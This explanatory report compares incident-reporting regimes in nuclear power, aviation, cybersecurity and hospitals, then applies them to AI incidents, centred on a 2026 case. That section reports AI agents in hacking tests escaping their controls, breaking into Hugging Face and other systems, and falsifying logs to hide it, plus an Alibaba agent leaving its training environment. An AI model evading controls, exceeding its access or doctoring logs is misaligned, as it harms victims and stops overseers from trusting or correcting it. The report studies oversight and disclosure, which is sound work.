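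The Soviet Union did not promptly warn other governments when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on a Saturday in April 1986. It announced the accident on Monday evening, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. By the end of September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to tell its neighbours and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at once about any release that could cross a border and endanger people there. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further details such as weather data and radiation readings.

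The treaty covers warnings only. Other bodies collect lessons, inform the public and criticise operators, each with its own rules about who may see what:

| Channel | Who reports to whom | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification treaty, 1986 | The country of the accident to the IAEA and affected countries | Governments, at once | The country decides whether a release is serious enough |
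| International Reporting System | National regulators to a database run by the IAEA and an OECD agency | Regulators and operators, after analysis | Few reports, and no duty to act on them |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, 1990 | Each country rates its own events | Everyone | Early ratings can be badly wrong |
| Reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, from the 1990s | Visiting experts to the plant's managers | Mainly the operator and the association | Outsiders cannot check whether the operator responds |

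The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and a country can deny that one happened. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, in harmless amounts, and no government reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia still denied responsibility. Because instruments abroad can detect radiation, a country that hides a large accident can expect its neighbours to find out, which probably does more to encourage honest reporting than the treaty's wording.

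The database is for learning. It collects reports on selected events, fewer than a hundred in a typical year, that explain causes in enough detail for an engineer elsewhere to look for the same fault. It is kept private so that regulators will write frankly. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA keeps separate systems for power stations, research reactors and fuel plants because a lesson from one type of facility is often useless to another.

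The public scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated 7. A single number is easy for the public to understand, but officials have to choose it before they have all the facts. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. Many people took the changes as a sign that the government had been hiding something.

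Peer review goes furthest, and nuclear operators started it themselves. After Three Mile Island, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they expected that another accident at any plant would close all their reactors. Its teams of staff from other plants spend weeks watching how people work and then grade the plant. Operators worldwide copied the idea in 1989 when they formed their own association. American companies face added pressure because their chief executives hear one another's grades and the industry's mutual insurer charges more for poorly graded plants.

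Confidentiality lets reviewers be blunt, but it also lets a stubborn company ignore them. The institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, and its owner did little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's private criticism had more effect after that. It sent the directors a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left.

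None of these channels prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tepco, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far above the sea defences. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit. Like Boeing, Tepco had the most important information and a financial reason to delay.

### How companies share warnings about hackers

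Cybersecurity specialists share information about attackers and about flaws in their own products. Companies find information about attackers much easier to share.

In 1998 President Clinton's administration urged each vital industry to set up a group for exchanging warnings. Banks started theirs the next year, and it now has thousands of member firms. If one bank's staff notice a fake login page that steals passwords, they send its address to the group, and other banks block it within minutes. Each message is marked with a colour that shows how widely readers may share it. Banks share these warnings even though they compete for customers, because the same criminals attack them all and reporting an attempted theft does not embarrass the bank that stopped it.

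Outside such groups, companies were often unsure what they could lawfully share. In 2015 Congress passed a law that protects them from lawsuits and competition rules when they share signs of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security also built an automatic exchange that anyone could join. Most participants took warnings from it and contributed few, a free-rider problem that the legal protection did not solve. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of warnings fell by 93 per cent, mainly because one large contributor, a federal agency, stopped supplying them. The banks' group is smaller and its members know one another, so they notice who never contributes.

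Flaws in products are harder to report openly, because publishing one tells attackers where to look. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, and they agree on a date for announcing it, often 90 days later, by which time the maker should have a fix. The flaw then gets a number in a public list called CVE, which the non-profit MITRE launched as a voluntary scheme in 1999 (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). In 2014, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords on a large share of the world's websites. With a shared number, everyone could tell that they were discussing the same problem and check whether their own systems had it.

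The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of software security flaws launched with 321 entries and added about 40,000 in 2024. Organizations around the world use it, but the US government pays for it, and in April 2025 the contract to run it came within hours of lapsing before officials extended it.

Governments have gradually required organizations to report actual computer break-ins. Dixon and Frase list American rules that give banks 36 hours to tell their regulator and credit unions 72. A 2022 law directs the government to require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. By one official count, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. A company in the middle of an attack may have to spend its first day filling in forms for several agencies, and nobody ends up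 with complete information.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the differences into seven choices, each with a tradeoff, as a guide for AI.

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning: franker reports, but nobody answers for the harm | Accountability: the guilty pay, but people admit as little as they can |
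| Who reports, and to whom | Staff to a body without powers: more trust, but no authority to fix anything | Companies to a regulator: it can act, but reporters fear it |
| Type of incident | Safety only: records are easy to compare, but miss violations of rights | Safety, security and rights: a fuller picture, but details of security flaws can help attackers |
| How close to harm | Only actual harm: few, clear cases, which come too late for the victims | Near misses and hazards too: many more lessons, but also a flood of trivia |
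| Enforcement | Voluntary: detailed and willing reports, but large gaps | Mandatory: better coverage of serious cases, but minimal compliance |
| Anonymity | Named reporters: easy to question later, but exposed to reprisal | Confidential or anonymous: safer for them, but harder to check |
| What happens next | Publication: everyone can learn, but lawyers can use it too | Restricted sharing: more candour, but outsiders cannot see whether anyone acted |

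The choice of goal limits most of the other choices in designing a reporting system. Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting the mistakes that others could learn from. Aviation handles this by using separate systems. NASA collects reports of mistakes, the FAA enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which can neither write rules nor impose fines, investigates crashes.

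Whoever receives reports needs the right incentives too. According to Wei and Heim, a regulator may prefer not to hear about problems that make it look negligent, while a separate agency has less to lose. The design of a reporting system also depends on how widely knowledge of an incident is spread. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories may each see part of a pesticide poisoning, so American agriculture has many overlapping channels. An airliner's near miss usually has only a few witnesses, most of them professionals.

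Vague definitions let companies avoid reporting. When rules on vehicle defects were unclear, American car makers told investigators that their defects were not safety matters, and one later recalled vehicles for the same defect. Precise definitions can have loopholes too. Some states' breach-reporting laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key.

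Fear of lawsuits also distorts reports. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But broad legal protection can hide a product's dangers from the people it has injured, as manufacturers have done with confidential settlements. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but let investigators use the same facts if they find them elsewhere, which is roughly what the FAA does for pilots.

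Dixon and Frase argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Companies would have to report serious incidents, professionals could volunteer others, and the public could report what both had missed. All three would use the same definitions, and an independent board would investigate the worst cases. Their main evidence comes from hospitals. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the voluntary system asked only about events that caused death or severe harm. Even so, the difference in definitions seems unlikely to explain a gap of about sixty to one.

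Voluntary reporting systems work better when reports don't embarrass anyone. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between airliners and wildlife, for which pilots don't lose their licences.

Combining methods leads to duplication, which has already made American cyber reporting hard to use. A mixed system needs somebody with the authority to merge the reports. Without that authority in hospital reporting, more than half the American states adopted the same list of serious events, but many rewrote it, and nobody can add up their figures.

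### Did reporting make anyone safer?

NASA calls the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports doesn't show it either, because a rise can mean more danger or more trust. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a fall in members' reports as an encouraging sign, but says the foundation will also check for "Reporting Fatigue", which would mean that pilots had stopped bothering to report.

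American airlines became much safer. A joint government and industry team calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. But many other things improved over the life of NASA's system. The TWA crash that inspired the system also helped persuade the FAA to require an alarm that sounds when a plane flies too close to the ground, and crashes of that type by large jets almost disappeared from American airspace. Airliners had to carry collision-warning equipment by the end of 1993. Engines, simulators and weather radar also got better.

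Incident reporting deserves some credit for aviation's safety equipment and rules. NASA traces collision-warning equipment partly to its incident reports, which also fed into the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing. If that is right, reports helped people choose what to build and what to prohibit, and the equipment and rules then saved lives. It would be a mistake to expect the same result from reporting without a regulator that can order changes.

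In nuclear power, too, nobody can separate the effect of peer review from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The median American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990, during the first decade of peer review. In the same decade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements, and operators replaced equipment and trained staff on better simulators. Peer review probably spread good practice faster than rules alone would have.

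Dixon and Frase cite a hospital example in which cause and effect are clearer. New York used its incident reports to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Numbers that small can easily change that much by chance.

The firmest evidence comes from laws that required companies to disclose thefts of personal data. States passed them at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent. A later study, cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent. In states that closed the encryption loophole,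 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. These effects probably come more from deterrence than from learning, since a company that must disclose a theft has a reason to prevent it. They support mandatory reports to an authority that can punish, which is nearly the opposite of NASA's design.

Telling people which problems to fix first also seems to help. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies must repair them by a deadline. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws on the list and 621 days to repair others. Some of the gap exists because the listed flaws were already more serious and better known.

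Incident reports help only if someone reads them in time. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found in existing records that, since October 2021, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about 1.9 kilometres horizontally and 120 metres vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were less than about 460 metres apart horizontally and 60 metres vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration already had this data, but it closed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport only after the collision.

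## Reporting AI incidents within and between countries

Companies that build AI models hold most of the evidence of what goes wrong with them, much as the Federal Aviation Administration held the records of near collisions around Reagan airport. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, which made it a practical question whether AI companies would report such evidence honestly.

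### The break-in at Hugging Face

During internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model and adds that the models were working with reduced safeguards. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

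| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers |
| August | METR publishes its investigation |
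| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |

Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly five days before OpenAI told anyone that its models had carried it out.

OpenAI was slow to explain its part in the attack. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page report at the end of the month, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier statement. It eventually published the technical report and let METR examine how the agents had behaved. That is a fairly good record for a company with no clear legal duty to publish anything, but Hugging Face had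 already made the attack public and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret.

The newsletter Interruptrr reports that Anthropic announced the first three of its four break-ins the week after OpenAI's admission. This is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's admission, because Anthropic did not wait for a victim to accuse it in public. It is also evidence that one company's disclosure can make the next one easier.

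### Who had to tell whom

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. The duty on providers of high-risk systems will take effect with the rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed. The duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A code of practice, which OpenAI signed, specifies deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

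If OpenAI realised this on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its statement, its report to Brussels was due on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed this publicly. But OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report, because the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI used the model that drove most of the attack only internally. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which weakens that argument. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August.

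California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
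- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody died or was hurt in July, so only the clause on deception could apply. It arguably did, because the agents had got round their controls and the tests measured hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could have replied that the falsified logs deceived its victim, not OpenAI, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 July, its report was due by 5 August. The state would have kept the report confidential and included only anonymous, combined information in an annual summary, starting in 2027.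 Hugging Face could also have reported the incident, because California accepts reports from the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so OpenAI did not have to report the July incident to the state. The Act will allow only 72 hours to report an incident, but after changes Governor Hochul obtained, its definition is close to California's. The bill the legislature first passed also covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this showed a higher risk of critical harm. That wording fits the July incident much better.

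China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network. Under rules in force since November 2025, ordinary operators must report incidents above a certain size to the provincial cyberspace regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Chinese officials might have known about the attack the same day, though not who was behind it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content, but they cover services for the public, not research models in a laboratory.

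| Arrangement | Deadline and recipient | Who can see the report | The July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days; AI Office | Officials, who must protect trade secrets | Probably covered, but open to dispute |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days; national regulators | Officials, as above | Not yet in force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; Office of Emergency Services | Officials; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Arguably covered, by one clause |
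| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours; an office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials, who publish yearly reports | Not yet in force |
| China's cyber incident rules | 1 to 4 hours; cyberspace regulator | Government | Outside China |
| OECD's incident monitor | None; it collects news | Everyone | After the news broke |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | None; the exchange | Members, with some lessons for the public | Did not exist |

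Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. In *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane argued that the government should learn of new harms through a reporting system and not from the news. Shaffer Shane suggested starting with the government's own use of AI in public services, where ministers can make officials report without a new law.

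### Databases and the industry's own proposal

Researchers have collected accounts of AI failures without waiting for laws that require reporting. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2018, had 861 entries by December 2024, half of them from 2022 or later, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Shaffer Shane writes that news outlets have recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. The totals probably differ mainly because the two collections count different things.

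The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news reports. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 pieces of information for a report, seven of them mandatory. A shared format would let regulators in Brussels and Sacramento recognise when two reports described the same event. The framework does not require anyone to report incidents, and on 16 July a monitor based on news reports could have picked up only what Hugging Face had published.

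In the summer of 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. A working group of its Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the proposal mainly for security incidents. Developers and companies that use AI would report failures to a body run by participating organisations, and governments would be "non-controlling observers". The body might later publish some findings and defensive advice.

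In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and a pilot, compared the SAFE plan with NASA's reporting system for pilots. Accascina once misheard an instruction that another radio call had interrupted, strayed into closed airspace and reported it to NASA, partly because NASA could neither punish pilots nor profit from the result. SAFE has no such intermediary. A network of companies close to the leading AI markets would define what counts as an incident, and developers outside it might never hear the lessons. Accascina argues that reports should be confidential and lessons public, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company involved can review.

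Under SAFE, OpenAI could have described the break-in privately to other members in July. Anthropic and smaller companies that run similar tests might then have searched their own records sooner. But OpenAI would have had no duty to tell them, and Hugging Face's customers would have learned nothing unless the exchange decided to publish.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Domestic reporting does not help a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has entered. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No treaty required the United States to warn Australia, even though the two are close allies. An incident between the United States and China would be much more dangerous. Nonzero quotes Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit EleutherAI, as saying that if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face, Americans would have treated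 it as cyberwarfare.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) proposed a channel for such cases in June 2024, before the incident and shortly after the two governments held their first AI talks, in Geneva. Those talks went badly partly because of who attended. According to Brookings, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to see the talks as another way to stabilize the relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage specific risks.

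Formal talks on AI between the US and China were supposed to start after the Beijing summit of May 2026, but the two sides disagreed about scope and timing. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng eventually held the first conversation as part of trade negotiations in New York.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced nearly the same agreements on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for AI). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two items in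 Beijing's words. Neither announcement defined an incident or specified who would answer a call.

Little new information about the channel emerged in November. On the 10th, Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials had hoped to finish a basic framework for crises by the Shenzhen summit and work out the details afterwards, 최 reports. But the Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), calls for stronger communication on AI risks without mentioning the channel. The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with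 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Three things would have to be settled before the channel could work:

- **The threshold.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the July agents had entered a Chinese platform and copied some datasets, Triolo's test would have required an alert and Chan's probably would not.
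- **The staff.** Bessent and He Lifeng lead for their governments, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but a treasury secretary cannot judge at three in the morning whether an intrusion came from a runaway model. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes.
- **What follows an alert.** Neither government has said whether the other may ask questions, demand that a system be shut down or send experts. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that touches nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

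If the July agents had broken into a hospital network in Chengdu, the hospital would have had to tell Chinese officials within hours, and they would have seen an attack from American computers. Beijing could have used the channel at once to ask whether the attack was deliberate. But Washington might not have known. California gives companies 15 days to report, the report would not have gone to the federal government, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part only about a week after the attack came to light. Until then, an American official could have said only that the government was looking into it, and Beijing could not have told whether that answer was honest. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. The channel would be of little use unless those reports were due within hours.

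A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also promised a memorandum on military crisis communications at the September summit. The promise suggests that both recognise the problem.

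### Incidents that nobody looks for

The existing deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. A company that does not search its logs may therefore never owe a report. A reader's comment on Accascina's article claims that Anthropic began to search its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. The same reader describes an earlier case at Alibaba, where a firewall caught an agent that had left its training environment. The team at first took this for an ordinary security problem and later mentioned it as an anecdote in a long research paper. These are one reader's claims, but they fit the order in which the companies came forward.

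Better monitoring is the usual remedy. In its technical report, OpenAI promises more monitoring and alerts in its research systems, closer checks on the reasoning that models write down while they work, and a central process for responding to incidents. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the technology to detect the activity but had not applied it to its own tests.

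Logs are weaker evidence when the system under examination can alter them, as the July agents tried to do. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting reporting deadlines to run from when a competent company should have noticed the incident, so that companies would not benefit from failing to look. Companies could still dispute what a competent company should have noticed, and someone would still have to discover the incident. Outsiders sometimes do: Hugging Face caught the intrusion and a firewall caught Alibaba's agent. Requiring victims and cloud providers to report attacks by AI agents would therefore bring in cases that developers miss, but it would not reveal an agent that misbehaved only inside its developer's own network.

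### Lawsuits and the comparison with pilots

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable. Other developers have probably noticed that OpenAI's opponents can use its long explanation of the attack against it.

An obvious remedy is to protect AI companies that report incidents, as American pilots are protected when they report mistakes to NASA. A reader who commented on Accascina's article thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer this protection, and they have good reasons to be reluctant. A pilot risks a career over a moment's confusion and usually shares the danger with the passengers, whereas a large developer chooses its own test conditions, profits from moving quickly and can pay lawyers, while the harm may fall on companies that never agreed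 to take part. The FAA's protection also excludes accidents, so an equivalent for AI would not have covered the July incident, in which agents had already done harm by breaking into another company.

The earlier calculation about countries that hide outbreaks applies here too: reporting is the cheaper choice when q, the chance of exposure, is above (L − A)/(L + H). For a company, A is the value of legal protection and H the penalty for concealment. With L, the loss if the incident comes out, set at 10:

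| Rules | A | H | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Small penalty | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| Small penalty, with protection | 5 | 2 | 42% |
| Large penalty | 0 | 20 | 33% |
| Large penalty, with protection | 5 | 20 | 17% |

With no protection and no penalty, a company that cares only about its own losses never gains by reporting. A large penalty for concealment encourages reporting slightly more here than protection worth half the loss, and it doesn't excuse anyone from compensating victims. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the EU's penalty of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover could be large enough.

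In July, q, the chance of discovery, was close to 100 per cent because the victim had made the incident public. For an incident that stays inside a laboratory, it may be below 10 per cent, and in that case none of these rules would be enough. Only auditors, whistleblowers or evaluators with access to internal systems can raise that chance. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. This makes more sense than protecting their employer, because an engineer who speaks up is in much the same position as a pilot who reports a safety incident.

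A law that protected only a company's report, and not the facts in it, would also be easier to defend. The FAA has roughly this compromise for pilots. Victims would keep their claims but lose the quickest way to discover that they had one. Requiring companies to tell victims directly would mostly solve that problem.

### Trade secrets, military secrets and rivals

Developers can reasonably object that a full account of an incident shows competitors how their systems work. Under SAFE and the state laws, officials or a trusted body see the details, and everyone else gets a summary. But companies tend to claim that embarrassing information is a trade secret. Accascina therefore wants every exception to have a time limit and a written reason, and says the company should be able to correct errors but not to decide alone whether publication is safe. This would work for most incidents, but when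 other developers share a flaw that nobody has fixed, even the summary could help an attacker.

Governments are likely to be less open than companies. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and neither the United States nor China will describe a failure in a weapons programme to the other. Sisson's distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks suggests a partial remedy. A state could report that something had gone wrong and where the effects might appear, without naming the system. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But a state caught attacking can call the attack an accident. The other side would want proof, which would consist of the details that secrecy rules protect.

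Even a civilian incident report can show a rival how strong a model is. OpenAI's first statement in July, for example, disclosed that it had an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. CBS News reported in September that Trump was generally reluctant to open up American AI to China, which makes sharing reports harder. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information passing through it.

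An alert could leave out most of that information and give only the time, the systems affected, whether the activity was still going on, whether it was intended, and a telephone number. In July, that would have been enough to tell a foreign hospital what to disconnect, but not to convince a suspicious government that the attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Governments will believe a short message only if earlier ones have turned out to be true.

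The two governments could build that record with minor incidents, where honest reporting does them little harm. Each could tell the other about every confirmed case in which one of its companies' AI agents entered a computer in the other country, however small the damage, and the other government could check the report against its own logs. Governments that saw other countries halt flights from South Africa after it reported Omicron would want to see a few such reports go unpunished before they reported a serious incident.
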